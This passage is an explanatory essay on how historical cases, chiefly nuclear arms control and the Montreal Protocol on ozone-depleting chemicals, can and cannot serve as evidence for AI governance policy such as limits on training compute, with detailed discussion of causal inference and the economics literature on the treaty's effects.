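# Historical cases of technology regulation as evidence for AI governance policy

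## How historical cases enter the debate over AI rules

International rules for new technologies go back at least to 1865, when states founded the International Telegraph Union in Paris because telegraph lines crossed their borders. People who argue about rules for artificial intelligence (AI) often cite cases since then. They compare AI most often with nuclear weapons, but also with chemical weapons, civil aviation, encryption software and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Some cite a case to show that a proposed rule would work, others to show that it would fail. Both arguments are harder to make than they look, because each case happened only once and AI differs from all of them in ways that may or may not matter.

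### Two claims in one argument

Some argue that because a treaty worked for ozone, a treaty can work for the computing power behind AI. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other industrial chemicals that destroy ozone in the stratosphere. The argument combines a claim about the past, that the protocol's limits caused CFC use to fall, with a claim about the future, that similar limits would have a similar effect on AI. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The protocol might have worked for reasons peculiar to refrigerants and spray cans, so the second claim could be false even though the first is true. Or CFC use might have fallen mostly for other reasons, and a limit on computing power might still work for reasons unrelated to ozone. Pessimistic arguments, such as "encryption controls failed, so computing controls will fail", also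 combine a claim about what happened with a claim about whether it would happen again.

Writers often treat a good outcome that followed a rule as evidence that the rule caused it. In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Fauchet (2026) observes that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, adds that the world has built guardrails around dangerous technology before, and concludes that it "can do so again." This argument assumes that the guardrails kept the weapons unused, but fear of retaliation is an obvious rival explanation. Paul Scharre, who writes on military technology, makes a related point about arms bans in general, in a passage reprinted in the AI Safety Fundamentals course reader *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. He argues that states keep to a ban because they expect others to retaliate in kind if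 they break it, and that the treaty mainly gives them a rule to coordinate on. The blog post *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) makes an explicit, testable causal claim that the Montreal Protocol's design explains why it worked when so many other environmental agreements have not.

Suppose a town has twelve crashes a year on one street, lowers the speed limit, and counts seven the year after. The speed limit is the policy lever, meaning one specific thing a regulator can set or change. Production caps, trade bans and reporting duties are other examples. To find the lever's effect, one has to compare the seven crashes with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the policy and which nobody observed. Now suppose the council lowered the limit because a car had killed a child there that spring, and the death also made drivers slow down on their own. The death is a confounder, something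 that influences both whether the authorities adopt a policy and the outcome that people later credit to the policy. If the drivers' fear alone would have brought the count down to eight, the new limit prevented one crash, rather than five.

The claim that a rule will work in the future needs its own evidence. If a speed limit reduced crashes on a street in one town, a neighbouring town may copy it and see no change, because only the first street had a speed camera. Better crash statistics from the first town would not reveal this difference. Someone has to know why the limit worked there and then check whether the same conditions exist on the second street.

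The Montreal Protocol is a harder case than the street. States agreed on several measures at once, so the protocol's success does not yet show which measure was responsible. National self-interest is also a plausible confounder. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar whose comparison of the ozone and climate treaties appears in the same AI Safety Fundamentals reader, argues that for the United States, at least, cutting ozone-depleting chemicals would have been justified even if no other country had complied. That self-interest gives a government reason both to sign a treaty and to make the cuts without one.

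### Why regulators look at computing power

People who apply the ozone argument to AI usually propose limiting training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Today's leading models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers train a network by repeatedly running data through it and correcting the weights. Each correction takes a great many floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are calculations such as multiplication and addition on numbers stored in roughly the computer's version of scientific notation. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains that the total depends on the number of weights, the amount of data, how often developers reuse the data, and the training method.

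FLOP, a count of floating-point operations, is easy to confuse with FLOPS, floating-point operations per second, which measures a machine's speed. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) gives figures that often appear in regulatory proposals: 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ FLOPS for a cluster of linked chips. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10²⁵ operations in 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours. A slower cluster would take longer to reach the same total, so limiting total operations is a different policy from limiting speed. The European Union's AI Act already contains a threshold in FLOP.

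One reason to count operations, even though the worry is what a model can do, is that general performance has improved predictably as developers applied more compute. Another is practical, because compute needs hardware, while the other two technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms, are intangible, and anyone who has them can copy them. Sastry and colleagues argue that the need for hardware gives a regulator four advantages.

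Large-scale AI training is detectable because it often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Scher (2025) points out in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that one widely used AI chip, the H100, consumes about as much electricity as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them draws as much power as a town. Chips are also excludable, meaning that a supplier can refuse to supply them, whereas a file that is already circulating is much harder to withhold. Compute is quantifiable, since operations can be counted and reported. Very few firms control the supply of chips. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI writes in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, mostly to designs by the American firm Nvidia, using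 lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

These advantages have limits. Scher is confident that large data centres can be found, but much less confident about small ones. Counting compute is simple when developers report honestly, but a treaty between rivals has to work even when they don't. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the international proposals depend on tools that do not yet exist in a form fit for governance, such as meters built into the chip and cryptographic proof that a training run obeyed the rules. Compute is also only a proxy for danger. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect better algorithms to make any fixed threshold outdated, and Sastry and colleagues warn that specialised systems, such as those for military use, could pose major risks with little compute.

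Still, the historical cases look relevant because compute depends on physical hardware. Regulators of CFCs and uranium also dealt with materials that somebody had to produce and ship.

### What researchers do with nuclear history

Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* reports that policymakers seeking a model for AI have looked most often to nuclear weapons, and recommends civil aviation instead. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear facilities, was a precedent for regulating AI. Scholars have also made many such comparisons, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 of their works.

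Hatz searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles, preprints and reports, pairing "artificial intelligence" with phrases such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation". Hatz then scanned titles, abstracts and introductions, and checked the reference lists of the works that qualified. To qualify, a work had to be mainly about AI risk or AI governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz excluded works that discussed a nuclear case or theory too superficially, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing law to particular uses of AI, such as weapons. Because these criteria favour authors who already thought the comparison worth making, the sample is useful for studying how people use nuclear history but is poor evidence of how often the lessons they draw are right.

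The works fall into four problem areas:

- **Early development.** These authors study the years after the discovery of fission in 1938, when scientists and officials had to make policy for a technology whose effects were still uncertain. Much of the dispute is over secrecy and whether it helped.
- **International security.** Here the subject is rivalry between states, and the borrowed material is deterrence, arms races and non-proliferation.
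- **International institutions and agreements.** The IAEA is the usual model, and verification, checking that others comply, is the recurring difficulty.
- **Domestic safety regulation.** This newer work draws on the rules for nuclear power plants: how operators show that a risk stays below a set level, who is liable for a disaster, how firms report accidents and near misses.

Most of these authors use the nuclear analogy without proposing to copy a nuclear policy outright. Hatz finds that the ways they use it require much less similarity between nuclear technology and AI than copying would.

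One use of historical cases is as a source of concepts for AI policy. During the Cold War each superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike, a condition known as mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the idea into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which no state dares to race for dominance through superintelligent AI because its rivals could sabotage the infrastructure it depends on. Whether that threat would deter anyone depends on facts about data centres and sabotage, so the argument does not need nuclear history as proof.

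Another is to widen the range of policies that people will discuss. In 1946 the United States put the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. Under it an international body would have controlled the raw materials of nuclear energy and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities. The plan failed, but serious people had proposed it, and that makes an equally drastic scheme for AI harder to dismiss as absurd. Ozone can do the same job. Scher, who wants a treaty banning AI training above a certain amount of compute, cites the Montreal Protocol only to show that such a thing is "not totally unprecedented", and then lists reasons why AI would be harder. Among them is money: the market for CFCs was worth about $10 billion, and Nvidia's shares alone about $4 trillion. (A market and a share price are different quantities, so the ratio is rough.)

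One good example is enough to show that a type of agreement is possible. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign for international bans on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI, argues that such bans are possible and lists treaties, including the Montreal Protocol, as evidence. The list shows that states can reach agreements of this kind, but not how often they succeed, because it omits failures such as the Baruch Plan. The campaign also credits the protocol with averting a global environmental catastrophe, a further claim that needs causal evidence.

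Hatz's remaining category is the cautionary lesson. The claim that such lessons need little similarity between the historical case and AI seems only partly right. Some cautions do rest on differences. For example, if IAEA inspections work because nuclear material is tangible, inspecting AI software in the same way will probably work poorly, because software is not. Other cautions are ordinary causal arguments about why something failed. Boudreaux and colleagues, one of the teams in the review, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and they warn against AI proposals that lock in one country's lead. Zaidi and Dafoe, also in the review, attribute the plan's loss of support to a combination of Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic politics. The lesson for AI depends on the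 cause, since a more open negotiation might succeed if secrecy did the damage, but a fairer draft would not have saved the plan if the Cold War did.

### What the critics object to

Critics of nuclear-inspired proposals say that AI and nuclear weapons are too different, and Hatz collects their reasons. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the economy. AI is also digital, hard to detect, and changing fast and unpredictably. Companies and other non-state actors do much of the AI research, and experts disagree about the risks. Hatz replies that these critics overlook the uses of the analogy that do not depend on close similarity.

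The reply succeeds as a defence of studying nuclear history, but it gives much less support to anyone citing that history as proof that a policy will work. Hatz acknowledges that transferring a policy directly requires close similarity between the cases. The review also repeats two warnings from the literature, that history offers no direct counterfactuals and that a single case is a sample of one.

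Differences between a historical case and AI count against a policy only if they affect the reason it worked in the earlier case, so a long list of them does not settle the matter. For example, governments built the bomb, but private companies build AI. This changes whom a law must bind, yet chips are as easy to count in a company's data centre as in a government's. A more serious difference that Zaidi and Dafoe identify is that further nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after a nuclear attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which more stops being useful. That bears directly on whether a state would keep to a limit.

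Critics of comparing AI to nuclear technology can get the history wrong, too. *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, an essay by the historian Röhrlich, argues that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses lay, and that states had to negotiate it. Röhrlich is responding to the common objection that nuclear technology has a hard line between these uses and AI has none.

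Writers who agree that the ozone treaty succeeded give different reasons for its success. *Lessons from Ozone* credits the design. Infobae's *De Estocolmo a Ginebra* (2026), a comparison of environmental law with AI governance, credits the circumstances: solid scientific consensus, visible damage and a replacement technology within reach. The difference matters a great deal for a cap on compute, because diplomats can copy a treaty's design, but a replacement technology would not help in the same way. A substitute for CFCs could cool a refrigerator without damaging the ozone layer, while a more efficient training algorithm would deliver the same capability, and the same danger, with compute use still under the cap. The research agenda *AI Red Lines* treats the question as unsettled and asks what initial conditions the Montreal Protocol needed.

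## What the Montreal Protocol regulated and what followed

Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the treaty that limited them. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued in *Nature* that CFCs survive the lower atmosphere and drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules, because the reaction releases it again. A thinner ozone layer lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, where it causes skin cancer and eye damage. Ozone loss from CFCs was still a hypothesis in 1974, and nobody had measured it.

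The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Finland, Norway and Sweden also regulated CFCs before any global agreement. Jehn, in a blog post on the treaty's history, attributes these early rules to voters' worries about health and the environment. Japan, France, Italy, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, all major producers, opposed regulation. Part of the fall in CFC use came before the treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused that part.

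In March 1985 states adopted the Vienna Convention, a framework for sharing research and data that required no cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by roughly a third. This Antarctic ozone hole was far larger than scientists had expected. Jehn credits it with creating the urgency behind the Montreal Protocol. That is plausible, although the cause of the hole was still in dispute when the diplomats met. In August and September 1987 research aircraft collected the measurements that tied the hole to chlorine, and 24 countries and the European Community signed the Protocol on 16 September.

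The Montreal Protocol initially required developed countries only to freeze their CFC use and then halve it by 1998. This was not enough to stop CFCs from accumulating in the atmosphere. In the late 1980s, the world was releasing CFC-11, one of the two main CFCs, about three times as fast as sunlight destroyed it, so its concentration would have kept rising even if global emissions had halved. The parties to the protocol tightened the limits in London in 1990 and again in Copenhagen in 1992.

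| Meeting | CFC limits for developed countries, compared with 1986 |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from 1989, 20% cut from 1993, 50% cut from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% cut from 1995, 85% cut from 1997, full phase-out from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% cut from 1994, full phase-out from 1996 |

At the two meetings, countries also added other chemicals to the treaty, including the solvent methyl chloroform and the fumigant methyl bromide. The treaty now covers nearly 100 substances, and every country belongs to it.

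### How the levers work

The schedules in the table cap each country's production and its consumption, which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 30 has therefore consumed 90. If the treaty had capped only production, importing countries could have kept consuming for as long as anyone would sell to them. Factories could have kept producing for export if it had capped only consumption.

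The treaty weights each tonne of a chemical by how much ozone it destroys relative to CFC-11. For example, a country that makes 100 tonnes of CFC-11, with a weight of 1, and 100 tonnes of the solvent CFC-113, with a weight of 0.8, has a weighted total of 180 and must cut it to 90. It could stop making CFC-11 entirely or halve production of both. The treaty limits only the total, and each government decides which uses to cut first and how to make firms comply.

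The strictness of a phase-out schedule depends on its exemptions. The parties had always allowed exceptions for essential uses with no good alternative. Jehn recounts that for methyl bromide, American farmers lobbied successfully for a looser test, under which a use could continue if a ban would cause "significant market disruption". This delayed the phase-out by several years, even though research at the time indicated that farmers could replace the chemical fairly easily.

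The treaty restricted trade with countries that did not join. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. Members also had to stop importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from non-members. A country that stayed out therefore risked losing both its supply of the chemicals and its customers, and Jehn points out that the pressure to join grew with each producing country that did. Jehn also lists products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvent. The treaty provided for a possible ban on those, but in 1993 the parties decided that it was not feasible.

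Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kg per person a year got a ten-year delay, and their CFC phase-out ended only in 2010. The parties also set up the Multilateral Fund in London to pay the extra cost of switching a factory or an industry to other chemicals. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million on offer if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The trade limits were also taking effect by then, so the dates alone cannot show whether the two countries joined because of the money or the threat to trade. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, reports that in November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027–2029, including $335 million unspent from earlier years.

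Three standing expert panels advise the parties, one each on ozone science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The technology panel judges whether a substitute exists for a particular use, which is often the main question in a dispute over a deadline. The science panel reports every three or four years, and its co-chairs raise new problems at the parties' meetings, according to the World Meteorological Organization's notice *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026). The panels cannot set limits themselves, so any influence they have comes from governments setting different limits after reading their reports.

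The protocol's adjustment rule lets governments change the limits quickly. To speed up the schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers, the parties need consensus or, failing that, a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The new schedule binds every party, including those that voted against it, without ratification. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. In London and Copenhagen, the parties moved the CFC dates by adjustment and added chemicals by amendment. They also created the fund by amendment in London. Mostafa Tolba, who headed the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) during the negotiations, called the protocol a "start and strengthen treaty", and the adjustment rule made much of the strengthening possible.

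### From substitutes to ozone

For the treaty to protect the ozone layer, users had to find substitutes, factories had to stop making the old chemicals, the chemicals had to clear from the air, and ozone levels had to recover.

Many users first replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which destroy much less ozone, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which destroy none. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) describes this succession and its drawback, that HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. The parties agreed in Kigali in 2016 to phase HFCs down as well. The world emitted about four times as much fluorinated greenhouse gas, the class that includes HFCs, in 2024 as in 1990, which is a rough measure of the switch. This figure leaves out users who stopped using this family of chemicals altogether, such as spray can makers who turned to hydrocarbon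 propellants. It also does not show whether the treaty led to the substitutes or was made possible by them, since large producers such as DuPont backed limits only once they had alternatives to sell.

According to the Ozone Secretariat, 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances have been phased out. This figure relies on government reports and covers only the uses that the treaty controls. The treaty does not control feedstocks, which are chemicals that a factory consumes in making something else. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) traces this exemption to an assumption that only 0.5% of the feedstock produced would escape. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and the emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes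 by about seven years.

CFC levels in the atmosphere fall far more slowly than production does. CFC-11 lasts about 50 years in the atmosphere and CFC-12, the other main CFC, lasts about 100, and old refrigerators and insulating foam still leak both. Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

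In the 2022 assessment sponsored by WMO and UNEP, the treaty's science panel projected that, if countries keep their present policies, ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2040 on average across most of the globe, around 2045 over the Arctic and around 2066 over the Antarctic. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists a new edition, with an executive summary already out and a full report due at the end of 2026, where readers who need precise dates can check them. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) gives a later date, with the hole recovering by the 2070s, but doesn't name a source for it.

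A single year's ozone hole is poor evidence for or against the ozone layer's recovery. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. Its peak deficit was 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring (NOAA, 2026). The chemicals in the stratosphere had hardly changed between the two years, but in 2026 the polar vortex, a ring of winds around Antarctica that traps cold air, was unusually large and strong. Clouds form in that cold air, and reactions on the cloud particles help chlorine destroy ozone. WMO's *Ozone and UV Bulletin No. 3* (2025) attributes most year-to-year variation in ozone to the movement of air, which can mask the recovery.

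Weather also affects the size of the ozone hole, so isolating the effect of chlorine means estimating how large the same year's hole would have been with more of it. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the 2026 hole, which averaged 9.6 million square miles during the peak season, could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals were still at their 2000 peak. This estimate covers the effect of lower concentrations on ozone, but not the treaty's effect on concentrations, since nobody supposes that they would have stayed at the 2000 level without it.

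### How outsiders caught the CFC-11 emissions

Governments report their own countries' production, and illegal production does not appear in the figures. By 2010 the limit on CFC-11 had reached zero in every country, apart from exempt uses. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was still falling, but that the decline had slowed by about half since 2012.

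The same bath arithmetic turns such a reading into an estimate of emissions. Suppose sunlight destroys 100 units of CFC-11 a year. If the total in the air falls by 50 in a year, emissions that year were 50. If it later falls by only 30, emissions have risen to 70. Changes in the movement of air also affect the readings, and after allowing for them the team estimated that emissions had risen by about a quarter. Old foam leaks steadily and could hardly account for that rise, so the most likely explanation was unreported new production.

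Researchers needed nearby measurements to locate the source. Stations in South Korea and Japan detected pulses of CFC-11 when the wind blew from eastern China, and researchers used weather models to trace them to the source region. Axios' *Abrupt turnaround* (2021) describes the source as factories there and lists foam among their products. The treaty's science panel also examined the emissions for the parties in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021). In the 2022 assessment, scientists attributed at least half of the unexpected emissions to the region they had identified. The rest may have come from places with no station downwind.

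CFC-11 emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to the 2008–2012 average. Much of the illegal CFC-11 is still in foam that will leak for decades and do some further damage, but researchers expect the effect on ozone to be small if the decline lasts.

The episode is strong evidence that outside measurement can expose what official reports leave out, but weaker evidence that exposure stopped the emissions. Emissions fell within about a year of the 2018 paper, which is consistent with exposure having an effect, but only China could act against the factories, and the air samples cannot show why it did. Detection was also slow, since emissions had been high for about five years before anyone published the finding. Scientists could narrow down the source only because two monitoring stations happened to be in the right place.

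The parties have not closed that gap. At their November 2026 meeting, they discussed new monitoring stations, especially in the Global South, but could not agree on arrangements for host countries, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They also faced another mismatch, between reported and observed levels of HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas. They asked the science panel for more analysis and encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily.

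### Several claims in one

The claim that the treaty worked could refer to any of these measures, and each could explain only part of the result. The Multilateral Fund cannot account for cuts in the United States, which paid into it. The trade limits may explain why countries joined, but each member still had to make its own firms comply. CFCs would have kept building up under the 1987 schedule alone, so any credit the treaty gets for the recovery of ozone belongs at least as much to the later tightening as to the original deal. Some measures may also have worked only in combination. Without trade limits, for example, a production cap might have moved factories to countries outside the treaty.

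Each link in the chain is also a separate claim, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Chemistry and decades of measurement support the claims that lower emissions reduce the amount of CFC in the atmosphere and that this reduction lets ozone recover. Air samples show how much CFC escaped, but they can't show whether the treaty made firms cut production. That depends on what governments and companies would have done without it.

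## Whether the Montreal Protocol caused the fall in CFCs

For three decades economists have disputed whether the Montreal Protocol caused the fall in CFCs or mostly formalized cuts that governments would have made anyway. The doubt came from the theory that, because no court or police force can make a state keep a treaty, a treaty lasts only if each member does better by staying than by leaving. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, used two mathematical models of such treaties. In both, when many countries shared a resource, a treaty achieved little more than the countries would have achieved separately.

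In a hypothetical example, ten countries share the ozone layer, and each can make one cut in CFCs that is worth $3 million to every country, including itself. If the cut costs $2 million, each country makes it alone. All ten would sign a treaty requiring it, but the treaty would cause no additional cuts. If the cut costs $10 million, no country makes it alone, although it would be worth $30 million to the world. A treaty could then keep four countries as members. Each would pay $10 million and get $12 million from the four cuts. If one left, the other three would stop cutting too, because they would get only $9 million each. A fifth country would not join, because it would get $12 million free by staying out and only a net $5 million by joining. The treaty would still have only four members if a hundred countries shared the ozone layer.

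Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, so on this theory it looks like the $2 million kind. That view has some support. Sunstein argues that cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if no other country did so. *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* attributes the treaty's successes to the economic opportunities that switching offered CFC producers, and contrasts them with the delayed phase-out of methyl bromide, where the gains were less obvious.

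But full membership could also result from trade sanctions against outsiders, as Barrett later described in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*. Such sanctions make each country prefer to join if enough others do. Suppose that staying out costs a country in the example $8 million in lost trade. The fifth country would then get $4 million outside and $5 million inside, so it joins, and the same comparison leads the other five to join. All ten now make a cut that none would have made alone. Full membership is therefore consistent with a treaty that changed nothing and with one that changed a great deal, and only evidence about what countries would have done without the treaty can distinguish the two.

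### The dispute over the early cuts

Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, looked for that evidence in the cuts that countries made between 1986 and 1989. A healthy ozone layer is a public good because every country benefits from it, whether or not it helps protect it. If each country contributes only as much protection as it wants for itself, theory predicts that cuts will rise with national income along a nearly straight line. Murdoch and Sandler found this pattern after allowing for differences in political and civil freedom and, less clearly, in latitude. *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* (Sandler and Murdoch, 1994) had already suggested that the treaty was perhaps more symbolic than truly cooperative. Murdoch and Sandler also applied their procedures to a European treaty on sulphur emissions and found that countries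 behaved differently there, so the test does not give the same result for every treaty.

A straight line is still weak evidence of self-interest, because a treaty that requires the same percentage cut from every country requires a larger cut in tonnes from large economies. Murdoch and Sandler also based their case on other features of the period: few countries had ratified the treaty by 1989, those that had not ratified it still cut their emissions by 41% on average, and developing countries cut theirs by more than 45%, although the treaty required less of them. *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* (Swanson and Mason, 2002) lists these points in order to dispute them.

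Swanson and Mason accept these cuts but attribute them to the treaty. Developing countries could claim the ten-year delay, and later money from the fund, only if they used less than 0.3 kg of CFCs per person. So they had a reason to cut their use before joining, and to delay ratifying while the size of the fund was undecided. This incentive can explain cuts only by countries near or above the threshold, since those well below it already qualified.

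Some of the cuts may never have happened. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, documents that the emission data were largely imputed. Firms kept their production confidential, so the World Resources Institute, the source of Murdoch and Sandler's data, had to estimate national figures from other quantities. Imputation can create the pattern a researcher is testing for. If a compiler divides a falling world total among countries in proportion to their income, rich countries will show large cuts whatever they did. Wagner concludes that the imputation appears to have produced a spurious link between income and cuts, and that it overstated the cuts compared with what governments reported to UNEP. When Wagner reran the analysis on the UNEP figures, the cuts did not rise in a straight line with income. The overstatement also weakens Swanson and Mason's explanation,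 because the cuts it accounts for were probably smaller than they looked.

In their reply, *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, Murdoch and Sandler (2009) defend the older data by arguing that governments were responding to the information available at the time, which was the Institute's. That may hold for what a government believed about other countries. It is less convincing for a government's own cuts, which the test sets out to explain and which the government was better placed to know than an outside institute. Their objection to the UNEP figures is stronger. Large producers probably stockpiled CFCs before converting their plants, and including stockpiled output would make the cuts look smaller than they were. The starting point may also be distorted, since a firm that expects a treaty to set limits relative to a recent year gains by producing more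 in that year.

The exchange leaves the early cuts in doubt. Even if the data were perfect, they would cover only the years up to 1989, when the treaty's first limit, a freeze, was just taking effect. A government that acted from self-interest in 1988 could still have acted under pressure from the treaty in 1995.

### Projecting a world without the treaty

Swanson and Mason also tried to estimate the counterfactual over a much longer period. They treated 1976 to 1988 as years in which governments knew of the danger but had no common limits, measured how CFC production varied with income in those years, and projected the relationship to 2050. They modelled production per person in 29 countries using the previous year's production, income per person and the square of income, with separate allowances for each country and year. The squared term lets production rise with income while a country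 is poor and fall once it is rich. With income in thousands of 1986 dollars, the coefficients were 3.56 on income and −0.111 on its square, so production peaks at an income of 3.56 ÷ (2 × 0.111), or about $16,000 a person.

In their data, only the United States and Canada were richer than that in 1988. As incomes grew, the richest countries were projected to give up CFCs on their own by about 2020, while production in the poorest kept climbing. Projected total production in 2050 was 2.3 to 2.8 times the 1988 level, whereas the treaty required zero by 2010. If the projection is right, Barrett's theory fits the rich countries better than the poor ones, because the treaty sped up by about two decades a phase-out that the richest would have reached anyway, but stopped a long expansion in the developing world.

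The estimate rests on thin data. The turning point depends heavily on the two countries just past it, and neither income term was statistically significant at the usual 95% level. The national production figures were again imputed. Swanson and Mason divided world output of the two main CFCs according to each country's share in making PVC, a plastic, and trichloroethylene, a solvent. They checked the results against American records and the 1986 reports to UNEP. They also interpret a dip in production in 1987 as the treaty's immediate effect, but the treaty was signed only in September of that year, and the same model shows a dip nearly as large in 1980.

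A deeper problem is that the projection assumes governments would have acted after 1988 as they had before. Scientists had only just tied the Antarctic ozone hole to chlorine, and governments would have known this even without a treaty. The discovery is a confounder because it pushed states towards stricter treaty limits and also gave them a reason to restrict CFCs on their own. The projection therefore probably overstates what the treaty prevented, at least in rich countries. It also leaves out China and every country that had not yet started to make CFCs, which biases it in the other direction.

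Atmospheric scientists have simulated the counterfactual, which they call the "world avoided". Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, modelled the atmosphere's chemistry, winds and temperature to 2065 with no controls on ozone-depleting substances. Simulated global ozone was 17% below its 1980 level by 2020 and 67% below it by 2065. In the tropical lower stratosphere, ozone held steady until about 2053, then fell almost to zero within five years as the air grew cold enough for the reactions that now cause the Antarctic hole. In a later simulation led by Paul Young of Lancaster University, the ozone layer collapses in the 2040s, according to E&E News.

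These models calculate ozone from emissions that the modellers choose. Newman and colleagues assumed that production grew by 3% a year, and Young's team assumed about the same. Their results are strong evidence that the ozone layer would have collapsed if emissions had grown at that rate, but no evidence that emissions would have grown that fast without the treaty. Newman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can predict how high CFC levels would have gone, and offer their simulation partly as a range of levels to choose from.

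The assumed growth rate matters because growth compounds. At 3% a year, production in 2065 is about fifteen times what it was in 1974, but at 2% it is about six times. Swanson and Mason's projection, which at least came from observed behaviour, implies growth of roughly 1.3% to 1.7% a year. Newman and colleagues' 3% looks modest compared with the 12% to 17% a year by which CFC production grew before 1974. But IGSD's *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026) quotes an official scientific assessment that calls uncontrolled growth of 3% to 3.5% an "extreme scenario".

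The start date of the assumed growth also matters. Newman and colleagues start it in 1974, so their simulated world lacks the treaty, Molina and Rowland's warning, the bans on spray cans and anything else that governments and firms did in the thirteen years before the treaty. The difference between that world and the real one measures the combined effect of the science and all the rules, and the treaty's share could be most of it or much less. NOAA's scenarios, in which growth of 2% or 3% a year starts from 1987 levels, come closer to isolating the treaty's effect, although they still assume that nobody would have acted on the ozone hole without a treaty.

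### Comparing chemicals instead of countries

To measure the treaty's effect without assuming what would have happened without it, a researcher needs a similar comparison group that the treaty did not affect. Countries are of little use for this because all the high-income ones ratified between April and December 1988 and the rest of the world followed. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025), published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, instead compares chemicals to test whether the treaty prompted research on CFC substitutes or whether, as Sunstein and others have written, industry already had them. A manuscript dated three days before the journal accepted the paper in June 2023 gives the method and figures in full (Dugoua, 2023).

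Dugoua began with 14 molecules that scientists and firms considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. Twelve come from a December 1988 report on how candidate substitutes would behave in the atmosphere, and two from histories of the negotiations. All are HCFCs or HFCs. Chemists had known of such molecules for decades, but industry mostly had not learned to make them cheaply in bulk, test them for toxicity or redesign equipment to use them. Because the main list dates from after the treaty, it may omit molecules that firms had already studied and dropped, and so miss some of the earlier research. This problem is limited because few molecules resemble a CFC closely enough to be candidates.

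Dugoua then searched the text of 2.6 million American patents and 1.8 million scientific articles for every name of each molecule; HCFC-22 alone has 39 other names. The search found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles that mentioned at least one substitute. Dugoua dated each patent by its filing date, which is closer than the grant date to when the idea arose.

For comparison, Dugoua used hazardous air pollutants, chemicals such as benzene and formaldehyde that American law lists as dangerous to health or the environment. Industry uses them in many of the same ways as CFC substitutes, but they are unrelated to ozone. Dugoua excluded three that firms had proposed as replacements for CFCs.

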